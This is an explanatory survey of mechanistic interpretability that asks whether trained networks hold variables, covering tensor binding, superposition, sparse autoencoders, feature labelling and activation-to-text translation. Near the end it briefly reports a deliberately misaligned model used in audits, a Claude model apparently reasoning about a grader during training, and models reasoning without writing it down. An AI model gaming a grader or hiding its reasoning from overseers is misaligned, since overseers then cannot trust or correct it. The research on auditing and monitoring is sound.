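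He made a related criticism of Jeffrey Elman's networks, which learned to predict the next word in simple sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that they couldn't extend what they had learned to sentences with new words, and Steven Phillips replied that traditional symbolic systems do no better.

### Binding values to variables

Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with a way to store variables and their values in a distributed pattern, and he gave the mathematics in a 1990 paper on tensor products. Each variable has its own fixed vector. To bind a value to a variable, the network takes the tensor product of their vectors, and it adds up the results for all the variables.

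For example, two units can hold both total and latest from the temperature program. Let the vector for total be (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for latest be (0.8, −0.6). At the start of the third pass, total is 27 and latest is 18, so the two activations are

27 × (0.6, 0.8) + 18 × (0.8, −0.6) = (30.6, 10.8).

Neither unit holds 27 or 18. To recover total, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in total's vector and adds the results:

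0.6 × 30.6 + 0.8 × 10.8 = 27.

The same calculation with the vector for latest gives 18. The two values don't interfere because the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. To perform the assignment total := total + latest, the network recovers latest, multiplies it by the vector for total and adds the result, (10.8, 14.4), to the activations. The activations become (41.4, 25.2), which gives 45 for total and still gives 18 for latest. The same fixed weights can perform this step for any two values.

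If a value is a pattern, such as the pattern for John, the network multiplies every number in it by every number in the variable's vector. The products, which together form the tensor product, fill a grid of units. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" give different grids.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts are not present in such a pattern. When a computer stores "John loves Mary", it also stores "John", which can have effects of its own. In the two-unit example, the only numbers present are 30.6 and 10.8. Someone can calculate 27 from them, but Fodor and McLaughlin denied that a part could cause anything if it was only calculable from the pattern. A defender of Smolensky can reply that later units perform this calculation, and that their activations would change if total changed. The disagreement is partly about whether a variable needs a place of its own. The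 stop signal in the compiled temperature program had no place of its own, but the program never had to change it.

David Chalmers offered a different reply in 1990, using networks that learned their own representations. One network learned to compress simple sentences into patterns from which it could rebuild them. A second learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into the pattern for the passive, "Michael is loved by John", without first unpacking it into words. It also succeeded on sentences left out of its own training. Chalmers concluded that a network can respond to the structure of a sentence without handling its parts one by one the way a traditional program would.

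This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn better than it answers Marcus. Chalmers's networks recombined a small, fixed set of names and verbs, whereas Marcus asked for a rule that works on a digit or word the network has never had to produce. Smolensky's scheme can apply such a rule, but he chose the vectors and operations himself. Researchers have since investigated whether training transformers produces anything like them.

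## Which parts of a trained network could play the role of variables?

Smolensky decided in advance which vectors would hold his variables. Anyone who looks for variables in a trained network has to work out where they are, much as a reverse engineer does with an executable. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic developed this comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022):

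| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Executable | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or direction |

Olah argues that nobody can learn what a network does by trying every input, since even 100 binary inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Programs can also have too many possible inputs to try, but people can understand them by reading the code, which is a much shorter description of their behaviour. A network's weights are also a finite description, but each weight only describes how one activation affects another, so people need to know what the activations stand for. Similarly, a line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. A layer may have thousands of activations, with far too many combinations to interpret one by one. Reverse engineers divide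 a program's memory into variables that they can understand separately. Olah concludes that researchers must divide activations in a similar way, and that this is arguably the central task.

The argument shows that people need such parts, but not that networks have them. Olah also found it hard to define the parts, which he called features. If any function of the input counted as a feature, "contains a car or a cat" would be as good a feature as "contains a car". If only properties people can name counted, the definition would exclude anything a network had learned that people don't understand. He preferred to define features as the independent units that a representation can be divided into, but admitted that this was vague.

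### Neurons

The simplest candidate is a single neuron. Programs usually keep one item in each byte of memory because processors operate on whole bytes. Olah expected some features to line up with neurons for a similar reason, which is that a layer's activation function operates on each neuron separately.

The two-unit example of Smolensky's method stored total in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and latest in the direction (0.8, −0.6). Suppose that total is 0, latest is 18 and the layer sets negative activations to zero. The activations (14.4, −10.8) then become (14.4, 0), and the calculation that recovers total gives 0.6 × 14.4 = 8.64 instead of 0. If each variable had its own unit, the activations would be (0, 18), and the function would leave them unchanged. Training can therefore favour neurons over other directions, at least in layers with such a function.

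Even so, many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Most of NETtalk's hidden units also took part in more than one regularity. If a neuron responds to both cars and cats, an activation of 5 doesn't show which is present, so the neuron can't be a variable for either.

### Superposition

A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. For example, two units can hold three features, A, B and C, if the features have these directions:

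A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The directions are 120 degrees apart. The network recovers a feature the way Smolensky's method recovers a variable, except that it sets negative results to zero.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 10 | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B at 10 | (5, 8.7) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All three at 10 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

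The readings are correct if only one feature is present, too low if two are, and useless if all three are, so the arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together. Neither unit stands for one feature. The first, for example, rises with A and falls with both B and C. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that interfere only slightly with each other.

Compilers also make variables share storage, as when latest and the average shared register C, but only after establishing that the program never needs both at once. Superposition has no such guarantee, so two features that were rarely active together during training may be active together later, and both readings will then be wrong.

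### Dividing activations with a sparse autoencoder

If features are in superposition, researchers have to find their directions without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

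x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant vector

Each d is a direction of length 1 that the autoencoder learns, and each z measures how strongly its direction is present. Training minimises

(squared error of the rebuilt vector) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where λ sets the penalty for using many or large z's. Researchers usually allow 16 to 64 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

In the three-feature example, B at strength 10 gives activations of (−5, 8.7). An autoencoder that had learned the direction B could rebuild them with a single z of 10. One that had learned only the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) would need z's of 5 and 8.7, for a penalty of 13.7 instead of 10. The penalty therefore favours the feature's own direction. Newer versions often replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many z's can be above zero. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest.

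Value-set analysis divides memory according to the addresses that a program's instructions use. A standard sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns only from the activations, without using the weights that read them. It may therefore divide the activations in a way that summarizes them well but doesn't match how the network uses them.

### Agreement between training runs

If a network has one correct set of features, autoencoders that start from different random weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing up the features from two runs. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of its directions was at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). Only 30 per cent of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B,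 and 42 per cent for a smaller autoencoder on a smaller model, Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given run appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature may still depend on the random starting weights.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They found that 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent. This is a better result than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the autoencoders were smaller. The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions, which changed only modestly even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.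 About 8 per cent of features were still unstable after ten times the usual amount of training.

The older kind of autoencoder, with the penalty described above, had almost no unstable features (0.3 per cent). But it accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK, so it gained part of its stability by being less accurate.

The number of directions also affects what they stand for. A feature in a small autoencoder may split into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Lewis Smith's *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough autoencoder might instead learn nine features, one for each combination. The penalty encourages this. If "red" and "circle" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength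 1, the penalty for using both features is 2, but a single "red circle" feature gives the same vector with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41.

In a related problem, called absorption, a narrow feature stops a general one from becoming active. Paulo and Belrose mention one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The first may stay at zero for "lion", even though the word starts with L. Someone who reads the autoencoder's output would conclude that the network treats "lion" as an exception, but the autoencoder may have introduced that exception.

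### Checks against random networks and random directions

Researchers often judge autoencoders by how well short descriptions of their features, usually written by a language model, predict when the features are active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained transformers. The random networks had learned nothing, but random weights preserve some of the regularities in text. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

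Korznikov and colleagues ran two further checks. In the first, they made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions common and others rare, as in real models. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in these activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well using mostly the wrong directions.

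In the second check, they trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed some of the autoencoders' weights at random values or kept their directions close to random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Agreement between runs is better evidence, because it distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed.

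### Subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 reliably, while the other 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Different runs divided the plane differently because a plane has no preferred pair of axes.

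Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed only in a day, a temperature, a colour or a similar quantity. The activations for the days of the week lay on a loop, in order. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly.

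If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, one direction isn't enough to represent them. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The second separates them, but it puts Tuesday (0.78) much closer to Wednesday (0.97) than to Monday (0). No single direction keeps all seven pairs of neighbouring days equally far apart, but the plane does, so the plane is a better candidate for a variable called day.

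Autoencoders can represent such a loop with a few features that span the whole plane, or with many features that each cover a short stretch of the loop. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, so the loop is hard to see in any single feature. This would also explain some of the disagreement between runs, because a loop can be divided in many equally good ways. They caution that calling these shapes "manifolds", a mathematical term for smooth surfaces, is "partly hope", since nobody has shown that they meet the strict definition.

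### Encodings that aren't linear

A subspace still has a fixed place in the layer. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small networks that store several values in the same place at different magnitudes. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols, chosen from 30, and then repeat them in order. The obvious variables are "first symbol", "second symbol" and so on.

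Networks with 512 or 1,024 units had a separate subspace for each position. When the researchers replaced the contents of these subspaces with those from another sequence, the network produced the expected mixture of symbols 91 and 100 per cent of the time. The same method never worked in networks with 48 or 64 units, although these networks repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences perfectly.

The small networks used "onion representations". Each symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines how strongly the network adds it. Similarly, a single number can store the digits 3, 5 and 2 as the sum of 3, 0.5 and 0.02, which is 3.52. The largest part gives the first digit. Subtracting it leaves 0.52, which gives the second digit, and so on. The network can also remove symbols one at a time, because it receives each symbol it produces as its next input and can then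 subtract it from the store.

No fixed weight extracts the second digit from numbers like 3.52, so that digit has no direction. But we can still change it alone. Adding 0.1 × (7 − 5) replaces the 5 with a 7, giving 3.72. Csordás and colleagues learned the corresponding changes for their networks, and these changes worked 83 per cent of the time in networks with 48 units and 87 per cent in those with 64.

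Programmers sometimes pack several values into one number too, and still call them separate variables because they have a definite procedure for reading and changing each one. By that standard, the onion representation contains variables, though their values are harder to reach because the network can only access them in order. The study covers one simple task and small networks of a kind now rarely used for language, so it shows that such encodings are possible but not that they are common. The onion method also worked 94 per cent of the time on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces. Successfully changing a value therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the encoding the method assumes, and such misleading successes are more likely if researchers may use any procedure to read a value.

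### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to divide. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

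For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The network used one component that was active for either kind of mark and another that was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step used the first component to find the opening mark and copied the value of the second. The second component is much like a variable called quoteType with two possible values.

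Another task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if it was inside another list. One component seemed to hold the depth of nesting, but it computed this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in ten tokens and one in five would both give 0.2. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. "Depth" was a good description on short lists, but the component held something closer to the proportion of open brackets. It resembles the hidden unit that stops at 60, except that here the researchers found the mismatch by tracing the computation.

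Even the remaining weights in such networks may be easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of these weights individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But weight-sparse networks are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt such networks will ever match the most capable models.

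### Dividing the weights

In Olah's comparison, sparse autoencoders divide the memory. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the instructions, by splitting each table of weights into simple pieces. Each piece measures the layer's input along one direction and writes to its output along one direction.

The averaging network with two hidden units can illustrate the idea. Its hidden activations are 2r₁ + r₃ and r₂ − r₁, which can be written as

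r₁ × (2, −1) + r₂ × (0, 1) + r₃ × (1, 0).

This divides the weights into three pieces, one for each reading. They could also be divided into two, one for each hidden unit. Both divisions add up to the same weights, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a division that lets the network use as few pieces as possible on any given input. If r₁ is the only nonzero reading, the network needs one piece of the first division but both pieces of the second. On a network that mostly received such inputs, their method should favour the first.

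The new method also requires that removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, makes no difference. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried random combinations. The new one searches for the combinations that do the most damage, which makes the test harder to pass by luck.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Attention in a transformer uses several parallel units called heads, and many of the pieces the researchers found spanned more than one head. For example, one pair of pieces detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The pieces were about as easy to interpret as features from methods that divide activations, and they split less. The researchers also edited pieces by hand, which changed how the model predicted words for emotions.

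It isn't clear how far this will scale. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. But in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that applying it to large models would take vast computing power, and propose recovering only the pieces that handle chosen inputs. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) divide weights in Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used. They point out that weights can be divided in more than one way, and narrow the choice by tying each piece to the activation features that it reads or writes. This fits Olah's view that nobody can understand weights without understanding activations, and it makes the result depend partly on how well the features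 were chosen.

### Knowledge held in no component

All of these methods assume that some component contains what researchers are looking for. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes a speculative hope that a complete list of features would let researchers check claims about everything a model might do, such as the claim that it will never lie. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that such a list might leave out much of what a network has learned.

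His objection draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can have knowledge tacitly, through the way it behaves, without that knowledge being explicitly represented in any part of it. Robert Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986) quotes and discusses Dennett's anecdote about a chess program, whose rival's designer said of it, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no rule like "get the queen out early" was explicitly represented in the program, and the tendency resulted from many other steps. Smith argued that some of what networks know may be tacit too. If the chess system AlphaZero prefers a move because of a long search through possible continuations, there may be no component that represents its reasons.

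Smith also pointed out that a component can have a clear job without standing for anything in the input or output. His example was a variable that counts passes through a loop. Researchers who interpret features by looking at the texts that activate them could easily miss a component like this, although a programmer would call it a variable.

One reader of Smith's essay replied that existing methods can't distinguish a network that lacks a full set of features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith answered that a mechanism with a clear function that isn't made of separate directions would be evidence against the stronger claim, and cited work on features that need several dimensions. He later wrote that he should have been more confident and said that the hypothesis "is wrong". By then, he valued autoencoders for exploring networks rather than for finding their true variables.

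Cummins agreed with Dennett that a system can contain information without representing it, but wanted to know where the information was. He described three possibilities:

- It can be implicit in the order of steps. If a program that diagnoses faults checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply, then reaching that check implies that the power is fine.
- It can depend on the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" lead to a particular house only in a particular town.
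- It can be in a rule that the system follows but doesn't store as data. A program with the instruction to move its queen early need not contain any belief about queens.

Ordinary programs have information of all three kinds as well as variables, so tacit knowledge in a network wouldn't show that it has no variables. The averaging network with one hidden unit has information of the third kind. The number of readings is built into a weight, so it can be found by studying the network's weights but not by searching its activations. The source of a chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early could be harder to find. Cummins imagined a program with poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents could exploit to draw the queen out. Part of the explanation would then lie in how the opponents play, so dividing up the program's memory or instructions would not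 be enough to reveal it.

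## How are network components given meanings in words, and how accurate are these?

When a researcher divides a network into components, the components don't come with meaningful names, much like variables called v1 and v2 in decompiled code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats describing the components as a separate step, after dividing the network and before checking the result.

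### Inputs that activate a component

The simplest method is to run many inputs through the network, list those that activate a component most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Berkeley could plot all 576 arguments in his logic problem, but nobody can plot every possible input to a language model, so researchers take a sample of text and usually look only at the strongest activations.

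The label a component receives can depend on which text researchers sample. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often shared an obvious pattern, but those in another collection shared a different one. The same was true of directions in the space of BERT's activations. Each collection covered only part of the range of activations that BERT can produce, so a label that fit every sentence a researcher saw could still be wrong about the neuron.

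### Probes

A probe works in the other direction. The researcher starts with a property, collects inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, and trains a simple classifier to distinguish them from the activations alone. A linear probe learns weights w and a constant b, and predicts that the property is present when

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b > 0,

where the a's are the activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the weights give a direction that the researcher can label with the property.

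Such a label can be accurate and still misleading, because a network can contain information that its output doesn't depend on. In the second averaging network, one hidden unit computes r₂ − r₁, so a probe that reads only this unit can detect without error whether the second reading was warmer than the first. For readings of 12, 15 and 18, the hidden activations are 42 and 3. Swapping the first two readings changes the activations to 48 and −3, but the output is 15 in both cases because an average doesn't depend on the order of the readings.

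*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions that people conflate when interpreting network components: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. A successful linear probe is evidence that information is present in a usable format, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information. A probe also can't reveal a property that nobody thought to test for.

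### Labels written by a language model

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work for the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. Collect passages that strongly activate the neuron, and record its activation on each token.
2. Show these to a language model and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
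3. Give a language model the description, without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some further passages.
4. Score the description by how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open-source pipeline for autoencoder features, with five other ways to score descriptions. One is detection, in which a language model reads the description and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. Another is fuzzing, in which the model is given passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

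High scores on such tests can be misleading because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and a judge using its label correctly classifies 90 per cent of the passages that activate it and 90 per cent of those that don't. The label would score 90 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly pick out 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and wrongly pick out 9,990 others, so fewer than one in 100 of the passages picked out would activate it.

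A label can accurately predict when a feature is active even if the feature has no special importance to the network. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that labels for random transformers often predicted activations about as well as labels for trained ones. In 2026 experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability, while versions with partly random weights or directions scored 0.87.

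The score also does not show whether a label describes what a component responds to or only something correlated with it. Bills and colleagues recognised this, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A label of the second kind may fail when the data change. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the highest-scoring GPT-2 labels more strictly and found that even these made many errors about which inputs would activate a neuron. Interventions on neurons that supposedly stood for a concept showed little or no sign that GPT-2 used them for that concept.

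### What triggers a component and what it causes

All the labels above describe what makes a component active. In a program, describing the variable total as the sum of the readings so far explains both the lines that update it and the line that divides it by count. A network component may need separate descriptions of what activates it and what it is used for. In the network that Churchland and Sejnowski described, hidden units responded to bars and edges of light but helped to measure curvature.

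Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). They had a language model write labels based on the tokens a feature makes more likely, rather than the texts that activate it. These labels described the feature's effect on the output better than input-based labels did. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best predictions of both activation and effect.

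The difference matters for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening a feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature one score for how well it captured a pattern in the input and another for how understandable its effect on the output was. Few features scored highly on both. Steering worked two to three times better when the researchers excluded features with low output scores. A preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. A label such as "apology", based on texts that activate a feature, is thus a poor guide to whether strengthening the feature will make a model apologise.

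### Translating activations into text

A label describes one component across many inputs. Researchers can also train a language model to describe the contents of a single activation vector. *LatentQA* trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. This training requires examples with known answers, which researchers usually get by putting the information in the prompt that produces the activations. The trained model may work less well on activations whose contents nobody knows in advance.

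*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that does not need known answers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses English text instead of a list of numbers. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h where it would normally receive the vector for a token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that makes the squared distance between h and ĥ small, and teaches the reconstructor to recover h from that text.

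The researchers measure success as

1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The systems for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and began by training both copies on its summaries. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of these summaries. The translations may therefore reflect some of Opus 4.5's guesses about how language models think.

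The translations have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. So the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In a separate test, automated investigators had to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Without seeing its training data, they sometimes succeeded with translations but did not succeed with sparse autoencoder features.

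Individual statements are much less reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, the translation named a source that the passage didn't mention. False statements about the text were common and did not become rarer with training, though most were related to the subject. Themes were correct more often than details. Statements were also more often correct when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the translations for themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

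### Do the translations describe the activations?

A verbalizer could produce a correct translation by working out the original text and describing that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared earlier methods with a language model that saw only the input text. On some datasets, this model did as well or better. Good results on those datasets can't show that a method reveals anything about the network's own processing.

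Harder tests require information that isn't stated in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, though a clever reader might have guessed it from the hints.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read translations of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the translations contained little that a more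 capable model couldn't have inferred from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether translations could explain a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to decide from a translation whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but more training and improvements to the method didn't raise them further. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done given a different prompt.

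For other kinds of information, the training objective may be the problem. As training continued, the translations became less likely to mention the mathematical technique behind an answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true statements and penalising false ones for the last 50 steps made the translations substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

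Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that reconstruction rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text explains what the activation does. They imagine a translation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy and they tested only statements about the input text. Their result therefore doesn't show that reconstruction favours true statements about the model's reasons.

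Another weakness is that the reconstructor makes a single guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. A second fits an activation of 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 one-eighth of the time each. The best guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for distinguishing them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three families of models, this kept the benefits of the original training and slowed the growth of false statements and bad writing. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce errors by training on preferences between descriptions.

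Some researchers accept less detail to use a simpler method. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "J++ lens" that uses one fixed linear map per layer to read out concepts as words. The lens can't generate a narrative about an activation, but it can still produce spurious words, which the researchers filter out.

Anthropic already uses translations of activations when it audits models before release. According to Bazzani and Mossing, these translations helped researchers find cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy direct monitoring of activations, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos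 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

### What would justify "this component represents P"?

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "feature" both for a direction in the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). The direction is a vehicle (the thing that represents), and the property is a content (what is represented). To say that a component represents P is to claim that this vehicle has P as its content.

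Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives three criteria for such a claim:

- **Information:** the component's activations carry information about P.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the component can indicate P when P is absent, and the network then behaves accordingly.

Harding proposes to test the first with probes and the other two by changing activations. The third is necessary because information alone doesn't account for error. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing glasses that reverse left and right. Their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but the person reaches in the wrong direction.

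A feature labelled "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku does fairly well on these criteria, and Šekrst and Geld use it as their example of a properly tested label. When Anthropic researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature became active before the model answered "Austin". This is some evidence that the feature carries information about Texas, though showing it properly would take many prompts, including ones about other states. When the researchers suppressed the feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento", which is evidence that the model uses these features. It also illustrates misrepresentation, because the answer would have been correct if Dallas were in California. However, the researchers caused this error. It would be stronger evidence if the model sometimes placed a small town in the wrong state without intervention,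 and the active feature predicted which wrong capital it would give.

The label "Texas" could still be too broad, because a feature that meant only "the answer is Austin" could pass the same test. If the feature also helped the model name the state's largest city, "Texas" would be the better description. The feature also belongs to a second network that Anthropic trained to imitate Claude, so it may not correspond exactly to anything in Claude, although the changed answer came from Claude.

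Use is easy to overestimate. In the averaging network, setting the unit that computes r₂ − r₁ from 3 to −3 changes the output from 15 to 13. Someone who had labelled the unit "it got warmer" might conclude that the network uses this information. But exchanging the first two readings, which really does reverse the change in temperature, leaves the average at 15. The intervention has to produce the change that a real difference in P would produce, and any change at all is not enough. (Interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on another input, make this easier to check.)

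### Beliefs and goals

A label such as "Texas" names a concept, but people usually explain each other's behaviour by what they believe or want to be true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should aim to explain AI systems in the same way. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. A system can have different attitudes to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or considering it 70 per cent likely. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes.

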